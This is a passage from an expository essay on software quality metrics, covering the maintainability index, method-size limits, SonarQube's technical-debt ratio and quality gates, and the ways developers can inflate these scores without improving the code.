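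Microsoft's limits are much more lenient. Its green band starts at 34 on the original scale, well below either of the old limits for "low". A function with the same volume and complexity per line as the one in the example would turn yellow at about 190 lines and red at about 320. Van Deursen could find no justification for these limits. Microsoft's *Code metrics* explains the leniency by saying that a red mark should mean a high degree of confidence that something is wrong. That is sensible for a warning, but it doesn't explain why green starts at 20 on the rescaled scale, and it makes green weak evidence that code is good. Other tools use different thresholds. DCM's *Maintainability Index*, the documentation of a current code analyzer, describes the same rescaled formula with a default threshold of 50.

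### What the critics object to

The most detailed criticisms come from people connected with the Software Improvement Group. Heitlager and colleagues worked there and proposed the firm's rating model as a replacement. Van Deursen had worked with the firm on risk assessments and draws on its analysis, so the two critiques are not independent. But readers can check most of their points against the formula.

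Van Deursen mainly objects that the index is largely a complicated way of measuring size. Volume, complexity and line count tend to grow together, so he would prefer the average number of lines per module, which anybody can understand. The worked example supports him. Cutting the function in half gains 16 points, of which 11 come from the line count, nearly 4 from volume and 1 from complexity. Raising the original function's complexity from 10 to 40 would lower the index by only 7 points.

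Van Deursen also cites a 2012 study by Sjøberg, Anda and Mockus in which four companies independently built the same application. The study concluded that people had underrated size as a measure of maintainability and overrated more sophisticated measures. The Michigan lecture cites a study of 24 common measures of object-oriented code, which groups data with the methods that use it. Once the researchers allowed for size, only four of the 24 measures helped to predict quality.

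Averaging causes a different problem, because it hides the few methods that are extremely complex. Heitlager and colleagues point out that most methods in a modern system are simple, and they suspect that the few complex ones cause most of the maintenance trouble. Suppose a system has one very complex function, with 1,000 lines, a volume of 20,000 and a complexity of 100, and ten trivial functions, each with three lines, a volume of 20 and a complexity of 1. Without comments, the system scores 56. If the programmers add 89 more trivial functions, the score rises to 101, although the complex function is unchanged and would score −15 by itself.

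That example is deliberately extreme. Oppedijk found that access routines, the tiny methods that only read or set a value, had limited influence on real systems' scores. His thesis, written at the Software Improvement Group, also found a significant positive correlation between the index and the firm's own model, though it was weaker than he had expected. Systems that score badly on one therefore tend, to some extent, to score badly on the other.

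Heitlager and colleagues also complain that the index is hard to act on and hard to explain. If a system's score falls from 80 to 70, people can't tell from the score alone what changed or what to fix. They also can't explain to a client why the formula multiplies complexity by 0.23, or why it puts comments through a square root and a sine, except by saying that those choices fitted the original data.

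They also think that the number of comment lines has no relation to maintainability. In their experience, comments are usually disabled code, and complex code may have more comments because it needs more explanation. Oppedijk replies that tools can recognise disabled code and exclude it, and that the many comments may have made the complex code maintainable. He seems right that a blanket dismissal goes too far. Some comments help a great deal, but counting them doesn't reveal which ones, so the comment term is a bad target.

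### The index as a rough trend

Coleman and colleagues, who developed the index, argued that complexity measures rarely capture how complex software inherently is but are very good at comparing one part of a system with another. A team could, for example, rank all its functions by score and read the lowest-scoring ones first. Ranking functions this way avoids the problem of averages and makes it less important whether 65 is the right threshold.

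Oppedijk cites a 1995 paper by Pearse and Oman that recommends tracking the index from one version of a program to the next. They found it steadier than the metrics it combines, because a jump in one doesn't change the total much. Even Heitlager and colleagues say the index is obviously more useful than knowing nothing about a system. Welker had used the index for about eight years when he wrote his article and still recommended it, provided that a person examined the code before drawing conclusions.

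Scores can be compared over time only if the formula stays the same, and Welker warns users not to change it partway through a program's life. This is a practical risk because there are many formulas. *Exploring Maintainability Index Variants for Software Maintainability Measurement in Object-Oriented Systems* (2023) compares at least eight, including one that uses only lines of code, and warns that the choice of variant could affect how maintainable the code appears.

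A trend can also penalise good work. Bugayenko quotes Tim Gilboy, a writer on code quality, who points out that a longer version of the same code can score much worse even if it is clearer. If a programmer rewrites dense expressions in the 50-line function as named steps and it grows to 60 lines, the extra lines alone lower the score by 3 points. This does little harm when the team uses the trend to decide what to read, but a programmer judged by the score has a reason to leave the code dense.

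### How exposed the index is to gaming

In practice, comments can dominate comparisons between programs. Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, ran several analyzers on 65,663 Python programs that 73 AI models wrote as answers to a coding benchmark, including Radon, which puts the index on a 100-point scale but keeps the comment term. The table gives averages for six of the models on easy problems.

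| Model | Index | Comment lines | Lines of code without comments or blanks | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87.3 | 3.61 | 12.3 | 6.3 |
| Grok-3 Mini | 81.4 | 2.72 | 11.0 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 75.7 | 1.15 | 11.4 | 8.1 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 65.6 | 0.03 | 12.6 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.1 | 0.02 | 12.8 | 6.5 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 64.2 | 0.02 | 13.5 | 6.5 |

Ranking the models by index gives almost exactly the same order as ranking them by comments. Programs from o3 and DeepSeek-R1 are nearly equal in size and complexity, and Pylint, another analyzer, reported an average of 6.4 issues in both. Yet their index scores differ by 22 points, and comments seem to account for most of that gap. The comments may have made o3's programs easier to read, but useless comments would have raised the index just as much. The differences aren't evidence of gaming, because the benchmark tests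 whether programs work and gave these models no evident reason to aim for a high index.

Welker proposed that somebody read the comments and judge their quality whenever the scores with and without comments differ by more than 15 points, which would catch some padding. But with CM as a fraction, the gap passes 15 points once comments make up about 4% of the lines. A team that followed the rule would have to read the comments in most well-documented code. That would probably be worthwhile, but it would remove much of the appeal of an automatic score.

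The worked example shows that teams could game the index, but neither van Deursen nor Welker describes a team that split functions or added comments to reach a required score. Heitlager and colleagues observed that developers instead dismissed the index because they felt they had no control over it.

This is surprising, given the obvious ways to raise the score, but the size of the systems may explain it. In a system of 5,000 functions averaging 20 lines each, splitting one 50-line function in half changes the overall score by less than a hundredth of a point. But the average score of the two halves would be about 16 points higher than the original function's score. A target for each function would therefore be much easier to game than a target for the whole system.

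## Method-size limits in monitored projects

Many teams set limits for each method, such as a maximum length, cyclomatic complexity or number of parameters. By default, RuboCop, a static analyzer for Ruby, reports methods that have more than 10 lines or more than five parameters, according to a programming book from Packt. A programmer can often bring a method under such a limit with one edit, and consultants have watched programmers do so without improving the code.

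The consultants are Bouwers and colleagues, whose 2012 article draws on 11 years of work at the Software Improvement Group. By then, the firm had carried out more than 200 one-time investigations of systems and was tracking more than 400 systems during development.

### Four pitfalls

Bouwers and colleagues describe four mistakes that managers and teams make with code measures. The first, which they call *metric in a bubble*, is using a number without knowing what it means. For example, nobody can tell whether a system of 100,000 lines is large or small without comparing it with its own past or with other systems. In one tracked system, the line count dropped sharply in July 2010 because the team had deliberately cut the amount of configuration. Someone looking only at the graph could not have known this, since the team might also have removed copied-in open-source code or accidentally deleted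 part of its own.

They add that people often steer such discussions towards how a tool calculates the number, sometimes on purpose, although the calculation rarely matters. For the same system, counts of all lines, of lines excluding blanks and comments, and of files all rose and fell together. That is a fair point about trends, but the calculation matters more once a team has a target, because programmers can then exploit its details, for example by putting two statements on one line.

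A *one-track metric* is a single measure used for a goal that depends on several things. For example, a small codebase is easier to analyse, but not if its code is highly complex. Using several measures can also help to find the cause of a problem. In one Java project, the methods for comparing objects were among the longest and most complex, and contained a lot of duplicated code. Such methods go through all the fields of a class (the values its objects store), so the consultants inferred that several classes repeated the same long list of fields. Those fields probably belonged together in an object that the design lacked.

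The opposite mistake, *metrics galore*, is to use too many measures. Every change then makes at least one of them worse, and the team starts to ignore them all.

The mistake the consultants saw most often was *treating the metric*, or changing code only to improve its score. They recognise it partly by how developers talk. One developer might tell another to rewrite some code because "the duplication percentage is too high", without mentioning that duplicated code is hard to maintain. This is a weak sign, since experienced colleagues may know the reason without saying it.

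Bouwers and colleagues give no figures for any of this, including how many teams treated the metric, and they had no comparison group of similar, unmeasured teams. Their firm sells measurement, which would give them a reason to play down the problem rather than exaggerate it.

### Three ways to shorten a parameter list

Their main example of treating the metric is a method with too many parameters, by which they mean roughly more than seven. The code below is invented, but the repairs are the ones they describe. A Java method that sends a sales report takes eight parameters:

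```java
void send(Date startDate, Date endDate, Customer customer,
          Region region, Currency currency, Format format,
          Language language, Address address)
```

The two dates belong together, so a sound repair gives them a type of their own:

```java
record DatePeriod(Date start, Date end) {
    DatePeriod {
        if (end.before(start)) throw new IllegalArgumentException();
    }
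}

void send(DatePeriod period, Customer customer,
          Region region, Currency currency, Format format,
          Language language, Address address)
```

This removes only one parameter, but the program now rejects a period that ends before it starts. In the original, a caller could swap the two dates and the program would accept them. Every other method that needs a period can use the same check.

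A cosmetic repair moves the dates into fields of the surrounding class, and the caller fills them in beforehand:

```java
report.startDate = start;
report.endDate = end;
report.send(customer, region, currency, format, language, address);
```

If a caller omits the first two lines, the code still compiles, but the method may use the dates left over from the previous report and send a customer the wrong month's figures.

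The other cosmetic repair replaces the whole list with a map, a container in which the program looks up each value by name:

```java
void send(Map<String, Object> values) {
    Date start = (Date) values.get("startDate");
    // and so on for the other seven
}
```

The compiler can no longer check what callers put in the map. If a caller writes "startdate" with a small d, the lookup finds nothing, and the mistake appears only when the program runs.

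| Version | Parameters | Mistakes the compiler catches | What a later reader has to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | Missing values and wrong types | Which values belong together |
| Period object | 7 | Missing values and wrong types | Very little |
| Class fields | 6 | Wrong types, but not missing dates | Which code set the dates, and when |
| Map | 1 | Neither | Which names and types the method expects |

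Ranking the three repairs by parameter count puts them in the wrong order, because the map scores best by far but is the worst for anyone maintaining the code.

A developer who misunderstood the goal would write the same map as one who was gaming the measure. A map can also be justified, because the names of the settings a method passes on aren't always known in advance. Similarly, fields are the right place for values that stay the same for as long as the object exists. So a reviewer has to know the program even to judge whether a repair is cosmetic. One clue to gaming would be that a developer uses maps only in code the tool scans and groups values properly elsewhere.

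### Testing the remedies

Bouwers and colleagues recommend using several measures but not too many, stating the goal behind each one, and talking to developers who change code only to improve the metric.

A second measure would only partly help to detect workarounds for the limit on parameters. A limit on fields per class might catch a developer who moves the dates into fields, but not one who passes the values in a map, which adds no fields. A limit on method length might catch the map, since taking out eight values adds eight lines, unless the developer looks up each value where it is used.

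Adding measures works better in another of their examples, in which a team tracks how quickly it resolves reported problems because it wants satisfied customers. A fix within days doesn't help if the company releases new versions once a year, and customers would prefer not to have the problem at all. The team could also track the time until a fix reaches the customer and the number of new problems. Their remaining worry, that a hasty fix makes later ones slower, would be harder to measure.

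Stating the goal should work well for a developer who has misunderstood it. A developer who is gaming the measure already knows the goal, so a reminder will probably change little unless the manager also changes what happens to people who miss the target.

The article suggests that teams new to measuring start with the length and complexity of methods and require at least 90% of the code to be simple, but it doesn't give a maximum number of measures. The remaining 10% leaves room for methods that are hard to shorten, so developers have less reason to disguise them. Reaching the target by adding trivial code would also take a lot of work. If 8,500 of a system's 10,000 lines are in simple methods, the team would have to add 5,000 trivial lines to reach 90%, or simplify 500 complex ones.

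The Software Improvement Group's own rating model combines measures in a more elaborate way. *Requirements for Automated Assessment of Spreadsheet Maintainability* (2011) says the model converts measurements of small pieces of code into system-wide ratings for properties such as volume, duplication and complexity. The model then combines these into ratings for four aspects of maintainability, and those into one overall rating. Each property has a stated purpose, in line with the firm's advice to its clients. For example, duplication affects how easily people can analyse and change a system, according to *A Case Study on Quality Attribute Measurement using MARF and GIPSY* (2015).

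The model's thresholds come from a large collection of real systems, so a rating shows how a system compares with others. The firm recalibrates the thresholds every year on private data, according to *Fixing Vulnerabilities Potentially Hinders Maintainability* (2021). Outsiders can't check the thresholds because the data is private, and a system's rating could fall after a recalibration even if nobody has changed its code.

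Using several measures gives less protection against gaming when the same edit improves them all. The model rates both the size and the complexity of methods, and splitting a method lowers both. *McCabe's cyclomatic complexity and accounting fraud* (2018), a blog post by Derek Jones (not the Capers Jones of the productivity paradox), gives an example with four if-else choices in a row. In one function, they have a complexity of 5. Jones moves each choice into its own function, with a complexity of 2, and the main function, which now only calls those four, has a complexity of 1. The highest complexity falls from 5 to 2, but the program still has 16 possible paths because each of the four choices has two outcomes.

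A reader, Michael Tempest, replied that the total across the functions had risen from 5 to 9. He also pointed out that splitting a function can make it easier to understand, and that cyclomatic complexity can't be used to tell a good split from a poor one. On a mailing list, Derek Jones agreed with a proposal to measure functions together with the functions they call, which would make the trick much harder.

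### A team with a limit of ten points

Unlike the consultants' article, *Cognitive-Driven Development Helps Software Teams to Keep Code Units Under the Limit!* (Pinto and de Souza, 2022) follows a single team for about a year, at Zup Innovation, a Brazilian technology company. The team limited each class to 10 points. Every branch, condition and error-handling block counted as one point, as did the use of certain other classes in the project, while the use of certain outside code counted as half a point. The engineers learned to see a class over the limit as just as unacceptable as one that doesn't compile.

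The average class had 59 lines, and in the largest service 96% of methods were under 24 lines. The limit may have helped, and the engineers thought it did. But the study had no comparison team, and de Souza was the engineers' chief technology officer.

When certain core classes didn't fit within the limit, the team split them over several files, often with names like PartialClass$1, PartialClass$2 and PartialClass$3. The engineers admitted that these names could confuse a newcomer and that the files were awkward to navigate. The team raised the limit to 20 for classes that defined the data services sent to each other, because splitting those classes would have changed the data's format. At the peak, 14% of classes were over the limit.

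The higher limit is a rule change, and the team had a sound technical reason for it, which they stated openly. The numbered files are displacement and closer to gaming, because the engineers knew the drawbacks, but they also discussed those openly and found better names in some cases. The study doesn't mention any pay or promotion that depended on the points. A limit can apparently produce these workarounds even in a team that chose it and believes in it.

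The limit also discouraged some useful work. The longest method had 70 lines and accounted for 8 of the 10 points in its class. When Pinto and de Souza asked about the method, the engineers saw no purpose in refactoring it (restructuring it without changing what it does), because the class was within its limit.

### Methods that are hard to shorten

Sometimes a developer has no easy, sound way to shorten a long method. Sagenschneider (2026), in *What extraction cannot slim, and whether function injection can*, scanned about three million methods from 580 open-source Java projects and found 168,466 with 26 lines or more. A tool then searched for a way to split each of these into pieces of at most 25 lines by moving runs of statements into new methods. It found no way to do this for 22.9% of them.

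The tool followed three rules: a new method could return only one value, could take no more than five parameters, and could not contain a statement meant to end the original method early. If a developer moves "stop here if there is no customer" into a new method, the original method keeps running after the new one stops.

The 22.9% overstates the problem. Such early exits blocked nearly half of those methods, and Sagenschneider counts these as fixable by ordinary restructuring. The study's other techniques, including one from Sagenschneider's own programming framework, also failed on about a quarter of the 22.9%, or 6% of all the long methods. A third of these were tables and similar data, which may be readable at any length.

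The study's limits on method length and parameter count can also conflict. When a developer shortens a long method by moving code into a new one, any values the new method needs from the old one normally become parameters, which may put it over the parameter limit. Moving those values into class fields would satisfy both limits, but it is one of the cosmetic repairs that Bouwers and colleagues warn against. The advice to use several measures can therefore encourage such a repair.

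The Packt book goes much further, claiming that enforcing RuboCop's default limits always makes code worse, because a developer who had a better version within the limit would already have used it. That is too strong, since a developer can easily overlook something like the period object until a warning makes them look again. But the claim is plausible for methods that can't be split cleanly. A Code Climate report on RuboCop shows that its own developers switched off the method-length check for the method that measures code length.

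### Looking for clusters below the limit

Researchers could find out how often developers do just enough to pass by looking at the distribution of method lengths. If a project has a limit of 25 lines and developers trim long methods only until they pass, it should have unusually many methods of 24 or 25 lines and unusually few of 26 or 27.

Nobody appears to have published such a test for method length, complexity or parameter counts. It would need a lot of code, because most methods are far below the usual limits. In code from Apache, Google and Microsoft, the median function had 3 to 10 lines, depending on the language, and at most two parameters, according to *Clean Code In Practice* (2025).

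The closest evidence is about line length. Python's official style guide, PEP 8, limits lines to 79 characters. *Exploring Line Lengths in Python Packages* (2017) plotted the length of every distinct line in several scientific packages and found a pronounced "cramming" effect in most of them. The exception was pandas, a data-analysis package, where developers seemed to break up long lines more evenly.

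This suggests that a limit can visibly affect code, but it is poor evidence of gaming, because a line-length limit is meant to make developers break long lines. A cluster of 25-line methods would be just as ambiguous, because it would include methods that developers had split well. To identify gaming, researchers would have to read a sample of the methods and preferably compare them with methods from similar projects that had no limit.

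They would also need to know each project's own limit. Sheffield (2026), in *Nobody writes 79-character Python anymore*, checked the settings of 4,847 popular Python projects, of which 1,905 specified a maximum line length. Only about a tenth of those chose 79 or 80 characters, and 62% allowed 100 or more. The old limit dates from terminals that were 80 characters wide, so these projects had a good reason to relax it. In most of them, searching for lines crammed in just below 79 characters would mean checking against the wrong limit.

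## Technical-debt ratios and quality gates

SonarQube, a static analyzer made by Sonar, checks code against hundreds of rules, adds up the violations and gives the whole project a letter grade. More than 100,000 organisations had adopted it by 2020 (Baldassarre, Lenarduzzi and colleagues, *On the Diffuseness of Technical Debt Items and Accuracy of Remediation Time*, 2020). A company can also use SonarQube's results in a quality gate, a set of pass-or-fail conditions, and block any merge or release that fails. A team can raise the grade without fixing any problems in the code, and sometimes without changing the code at all.

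### From rule violations to a letter grade

Sonar's *Understanding measures and metrics* describes how SonarQube currently calculates technical debt. Every rule has an estimate, in minutes, of how long it takes to fix one violation. SonarQube adds up the estimates for all the violations of maintainability rules it finds, and the total is the project's technical debt. Programmers normally use the term for any shortcut that makes later changes take more work, but SonarQube counts only the shortcuts it has a rule for.

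A large project nearly always has more debt than a small one, so SonarQube divides the debt by an estimate of what the code cost to write:

technical-debt ratio = technical debt ÷ (cost per line × lines of code)

The default cost is 30 minutes per line, or 16 lines in an eight-hour day. That is plausible as an average that includes design and testing, and not far from the 500 statements a month that Capers Jones used for planning. Blank lines and comments don't count as lines of code, so the comment padding that raises the maintainability index doesn't affect the debt ratio.

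The ratio then determines the grade.

| Grade | Technical-debt ratio |
|---|---|
| A | up to 5% |
| B | 5% to under 10% |
| C | 10% to under 20% |
| D | 20% to under 50% |
| E | 50% or more |

Sonar lists a technical-debt ratio of exactly 5% under both the A and B ratings. In its example, a project with 63,987 lines of code and 122,563 minutes of debt has a ratio of 6.4%, which is a B.

The ratio comes from an earlier quality model called SQALE. Freddy Mallet, a co-founder of Sonar, presented SQALE as a way to explain the state of code in financial terms to people who don't program. A finance director, for example, can understand "6% of what it cost to build" without being able to read the code. But both parts of the ratio are estimates, and nobody has timed the repairs or the writing.

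An A isn't hard to get. At the default cost, the 5% limit for an A allows one and a half minutes of debt per line, so a project could have a ten-minute issue every seven lines and still get one. All 21 open-source Java projects that Baldassarre and colleagues studied had an A for maintainability, so a target of A would have required no changes, even though the analyzer had found 25,497 maintainability issues in them. Their debt ratios, calculated from the study's figures for debt and size, range from about 0.6% to 4.3%, with a median of about 1.5%.

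### The same debt at 6%, 4.8% and 3%

Suppose a project in worse shape than those has 10,000 lines of code and 300 hours of debt. At 30 minutes per line, the code took 5,000 hours to write, so the ratio is 6% and the grade is B. The team has been told to reach an A.

| What the team does | Lines | Debt | Cost per line | Estimated cost to write | Ratio | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 300 hours | 30 minutes | 5,000 hours | 6% | B |
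| Repairs 60 hours of debt | 10,000 | 240 hours | 30 minutes | 5,000 hours | 4.8% | A |
| Adds 2,500 lines without issues | 12,500 | 300 hours | 30 minutes | 6,250 hours | 4.8% | A |
| Raises the assumed cost per line | 10,000 | 300 hours | 60 minutes | 10,000 hours | 3% | A |

A dashboard that shows only the ratio doesn't show whether a team repaired 60 hours of debt or added 2,500 lines and repaired none. The change in the assumed cost lowers the ratio more than either of these and takes about a minute.

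Adding clean code is legitimate if customers need it. The project then has fewer problems per line, which is all the ratio measures. The code is padding if the team writes it to improve the ratio. On Sonar's assumptions, writing 2,500 lines at 30 minutes each would take 1,250 hours, while the repairs would take only 60. But code that doesn't have to do anything useful takes far less than 30 minutes per line, and an AI code generator can produce 2,500 lines of it very cheaply.

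The ratio can also penalise removing code, as Bill Atkinson's form did at Apple. If the team later finds that the 2,500 lines are unused and deletes them, the ratio returns to 6% and the project drops back to a B.

SonarQube's grades for reliability and security don't have this weakness, because they depend on the worst open issue. One issue of the most serious kind gives a project an E, whatever its size, and 16 of the 21 Java projects had an E for reliability. The study had deliberately looked for projects with poor grades, though it didn't require an E. A team can't raise such a grade by adding clean code, but it also can't raise it by fixing only nine of ten equally serious bugs.

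### Settings that move the grade

*Cost per line.* A system administrator can change the assumed cost for every project on the server, as well as the grade boundaries. Sonar also lets a company set both values on the machine that runs its builds, so whoever controls the build may be able to change them too. A higher cost may be justified, for example in a regulated industry where every line needs a lot of paperwork. The change is easy to detect if somebody looks, because the ratio halves while the debt and the number of lines stay the same. Anybody who knows those three figures can calculate the assumed cost. In the example, 300 hours is 3% of 10,000 hours, which is an hour per line.

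*Active rules.* A company chooses which rules the analyzer applies and records the choice in a quality profile that several projects may share. Whoever administers the profile can switch a rule off, and its issues then disappear from all those projects. Switching off a few rules can remove many issues. In the 21 Java projects, SonarQube found violations of 251 rules, but ten of them accounted for 39% of all issues. The sign of a rule change is that issues of one kind vanish together, with no change to the code. This pattern alone can't show whether a team was gaming the target, because Bouwers and colleagues recommended this kind of pruning to teams overwhelmed by default settings.

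*Excluded files.* According to Sonar's *Introduction*, the project team decides which files the analyzer reads. Administrators can also impose exclusions on all projects, which a project can't override. Excluding a file removes its lines as well as its debt, so the ratio falls only if the file has more debt per line than average. If 1,000 of the 10,000 lines contain 100 of the 300 hours of debt, excluding them lowers the ratio to 4.4% (200 hours of debt against 4,500 hours of writing). The drop to 9,000 lines is a clue that code was excluded. Teams have good reasons to exclude code that they didn't write or that a tool generates, but moving their own bad code into an excluded folder would be displacement.

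*Issue status.* Anyone with permission to administer a project's issues can mark an issue as a false positive (the analyzer was wrong) or as accepted (the team will fix it later). According to Sonar's *Editing issues*, SonarQube leaves both kinds out of its ratings and updates the quality gate immediately. Users can change many issues in one step, and explanatory comments are optional. These comments appear on each issue's activity page, but a manager who sees only the grade has no reason to open it. Special comments in the code can also keep issues out of the ratings.

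Developers who mark a warning as a false positive are often right. *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2024) collected 100 false positives in SonarQube's Java rules that users had reported between 2018 and 2022 and that Sonar's developers had confirmed and fixed. Dismissing those warnings before the fix made the issue count more accurate.

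Excluding accepted issues from the ratio is harder to defend, because they are by definition real problems that nobody has fixed. If the team in the example accepts 60 hours' worth of issues, its ratio falls to 4.8%, just as if it had fixed them. A team might have a good reason to accept an issue, such as a repair that has to wait for another change, but the grade would be more accurate if it included the debt until the repair was made.

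*The definition of new code.* SonarQube calculates most measures twice, once for all the code and once for new code, meaning code that the team has recently added or changed. A company can define "recently" for the whole server, a project or a single branch (a separate line of development). One option is a fixed number of days, up to 90. With a setting of 30 days, Sonar explains, an issue that nobody touches for 30 days stops being new and becomes part of the overall code. Another option is everything since the previous version. In a thread on Sonar's user forum, *New Code on reference branch fails when compared to previous version*, a user was puzzled that code more than a year old still counted as new. The project's version label probably hadn't changed in that time. Changing the label therefore starts a new period, in which earlier unrepaired issues no longer count as new, and nobody would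 notice because version numbers change routinely.

According to Sonar's *Understanding quality gates*, a user with permission to administer quality gates can write one with weaker conditions, and a project manager can switch a project from one gate to another. SonarQube keeps a history of a project's gate results, so anyone reading it can at least see when a long run of failures ended and ask what happened that day.

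It is unclear how often teams use these settings to get past a gate. The forum has only weak anecdotes. In *SonarQube 7.1 Issues Permissions*, a user wants only testers to be able to close issues, so that developers can't close them to "push forward with a deployment". The user may have seen this happen or only imagined it, but doesn't describe a case. The remedy was to withhold the permission to administer issues from developers.

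In *Issue - sonar.coverage.exclusions - not working* (2025), a team has told SonarQube to ignore certain files when calculating test coverage, but the team's quality gate keeps failing because the setting doesn't work. The files include a folder of website scripts, possibly third-party code that the team had no reason to test, so the exclusion may be legitimate even though it looks suspicious while the gate is failing. Both posts come from people asking for technical help, and someone gaming a gate would be unlikely to explain it to the vendor.

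### How long the repairs really take

All of this assumes that 300 hours of estimated debt would take 300 hours to repair. Baldassarre and colleagues tested the estimates with 81 final-year computer science students at the University of Bari, whom they regard as representative of junior developers. Teams of two to five students repaired issues in open-source Java projects of more than 10,000 lines. Each team had to bring its project to an A for reliability, security and maintainability, and to cut the debt to no more than two or three days. The students chose which issues to repair and recorded how long each one took, including the time spent understanding the code but excluding the time spent running the tests.

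Across 3,636 repairs, only 23% of SonarQube's time estimates were within 25% of the recorded time, and 35% were within 50%. Most were too high. On average, the repairs took 30% less time than SonarQube had estimated, according to the study's table, or 26% less, according to its text.

The study defines the error as the actual time minus the estimate, divided by the actual time. By that formula, an underestimate cannot exceed 100%, but the tables contain average underestimates of several hundred per cent. The researchers seem to have divided by the estimate instead, and the percentages here are interpreted that way.

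| SonarQube's estimate | Repairs | Average difference in recorded time |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 minutes | 2,492 | 20% less |
| 10 to 20 minutes | 947 | 50% less |
| 20 to 30 minutes | 173 | 56% less |

Repetition may explain part of the difference. The students fixed 274 violations of one rule, all in the same project, in about a third of the estimated time. SonarQube adds the full estimate for every violation, even though a developer who has made the same correction dozens of times can repeat it with little thought.

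The recorded times aren't entirely reliable either. In one project, at least half of the 496 recorded times matched SonarQube's estimate exactly. Some exact matches are expected when people round to five minutes, but some students may have copied the estimate. In another project, about half of the 65 repairs had almost no time recorded, perhaps because the students fixed several issues together and logged the time under one of them.

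The students were also free to choose which issues to repair, and they repaired about 13% of those in the projects. A team that has to remove a certain number of estimated hours can do so fastest by picking the issues with the most inflated estimates. If the students did that, consciously or not, the estimates for the remaining issues may be less inflated. The study doesn't report whether they did, but developers with a debt target at work would have the same incentive. They could honestly repair every issue they touched and still leave until last the difficult ones, whose repair time SonarQube underestimates. This would be a version of Austin's distortion in which the neglected tasks are measured along with the favored ones.

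The errors are large enough to change a grade. If every repair in the 6% project took 30% less time than SonarQube estimated, the true ratio would be 4.2% and the project would already qualify for an A. That correction lowers the ratio more than adding 2,500 lines does.

### Whether the violations matter

A debt figure that is wrong about repair times could still be useful if code with more violations caused more trouble later. Valentina Lenarduzzi, a co-author of the Bari study, examined this with other colleagues. According to a summary by Baldassarre and colleagues, the research found that classes with violations were no more prone to faults than classes without them, and only slightly more likely to change.

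Cui and colleagues cite two studies with similar findings about analyzers in general. In one, the tools found only 4.5% of the known faults in a standard collection. In the other, 96% of their warnings were judged spurious when compared with known faults.

The ratio is meant to measure maintainability, and code can be free of faults and still be miserable to work with. A better test is therefore whether debt slows developers down. Baldassarre and colleagues also mention an earlier study of this, in which technical debt as SonarQube calculates it didn't seem to have much effect on how long developers took to add features or fix bugs.

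That is a more serious problem for the ratio than the missing link with faults, because "debt" is supposed to mean future effort. Individual warnings can still be useful, since a developer who reads one and sees that it is right learns something about the code. But there is little reason to think that a project at 4.8% will take less effort to maintain than a similar one at 6%, and so little reason to make a team get below a threshold between them.

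### Test coverage in the gate

Sonar's default gate, Sonar way, sets four conditions for new code. There must be no new issues, and someone must have reviewed every security hotspot (security-sensitive code that needs a human decision). No more than 3% of the new lines may be duplicates, and tests must cover at least 80% of the new code.

Coverage is the share of the code that runs during the tests. SonarQube combines two counts, the lines that ran and the outcomes of conditions such as "is the price over 100?". Neither count depends on whether the tests checked the result. In this invented Java example, a method takes 10 off any price above 100:

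```java
int discount(int price) {
    if (price > 100)
        return price - 10;
    return price;
}

@Test
void testDiscount() {
    discount(50);
    discount(150);
}
```

The test runs every line and both outcomes of the condition, so coverage is 100%. But it has no assertion, the statement in a test that compares a result with the expected value. If a programmer mistypes the minus sign as a plus, the shop charges 160 instead of 140 and the test still passes. The missing statement is one line long:

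```java
assertEquals(140, discount(150));
```

Adding an assertion to a test doesn't change its coverage, so a developer who is short of coverage can pass the gate by writing tests that call many methods and ignore what they return. Such tests have some value because they fail if a method crashes, and many people who write them are probably in a hurry rather than cheating.

A coverage report can't show how common tests without assertions are, because they give the same figures as tests with assertions. To find them, someone has to read the tests, or put deliberate faults into the code and see whether any test fails. The gate offers a partial defence, because SonarQube also checks test code for maintainability and reliability issues, and an analyzer can report a test that contains no assertion. But a developer can get around this check by adding an assertion that is always true, such as 1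 equals 1.

Coverage requirements vary. ONAP, an open-source project for running telephone networks, required more than 55% for its bronze level, well below Sonar's 80%. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because ONAP copied its coverage formula from an earlier edition of Sonar's documentation. That formula counts both outcomes of every condition, true and false, while the current formula counts only conditions that were true at least once. If the test above called the method only with 150, the old formula would give 60% and the new one 75%.

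By default, SonarQube ignores the coverage condition until a change has at least 20 new lines that tests could cover, and the duplication condition until it has 20 new lines of any kind. In *Quality Gate passed despite coverage condition not reached*, a user asks why a pull request passed with less than the 65% coverage that the gate required. It passed because it had only eight new lines. The exemption makes sense, because otherwise a change whose only coverable line was untested would score 0% and fail, and Sonar had found in its own work that such small gaps weren't worth fixing.

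The exemption for small changes also gives developers a way around the gate. Someone with 60 untested lines could submit them as four pull requests of 15 lines each, and none would have to meet the condition. But SonarQube also applies the gate to the branch the changes are merged into, where all 60 lines count together for as long as they are new. Project administrators can also switch the exemption off.

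### Gating only new code

Sonar itself advises companies not to focus on total debt. Olivier Gaudin's *Water Leak Changes the Game for Technical Debt Management* compares old debt to water on the floor. Someone with a burst pipe plugs the leak before mopping, and a software team should likewise stop adding debt before clearing the old debt.

Gaudin, who founded the company, argues that the usual alternative, in which a separate quality team reviews the whole application just before release, has failed for years. By then everybody wants to ship. The developers object that the reviewers don't know the context, and each project negotiates its own standard until nobody takes the standard seriously. With a gate on new code, developers hear about a problem the day after they cause it, while they still remember the code. Every project can meet the same conditions, however bad its history, and the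 old debt shrinks as developers replace old code in the normal course of work. Sonar's customers generally say they change about 20% of their code each year, and Gaudin thinks the code nobody changes doesn't need to be clean.

This deals with several of the problems above. A large, clean codebase can't help new code pass, because the old lines don't count. The default gate on SonarQube Server allows no new issues, so adding clean lines to a change doesn't help either. The default gate for Sonar's cloud service is less strict. It requires an A for maintainability on new code, and that grade is based on the debt ratio. At the default estimate of 30 minutes of development time per line, a 200-line change represents 100 hours, so it can contain up to five hours of debt and still get an A. Sonar admits that conditions based on grades let some debt through and recommends allowing no new issues.

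With a limit of zero, every warning blocks the merge, including false positives. A developer on a deadline can fix the code or, if she has permission, mark the issue as accepted. Under the old ratio, one more issue hardly mattered, so there was little reason to hide it. A stricter gate probably leads to both more fixes and more dismissals, and the gate result alone doesn't show which let the change through.

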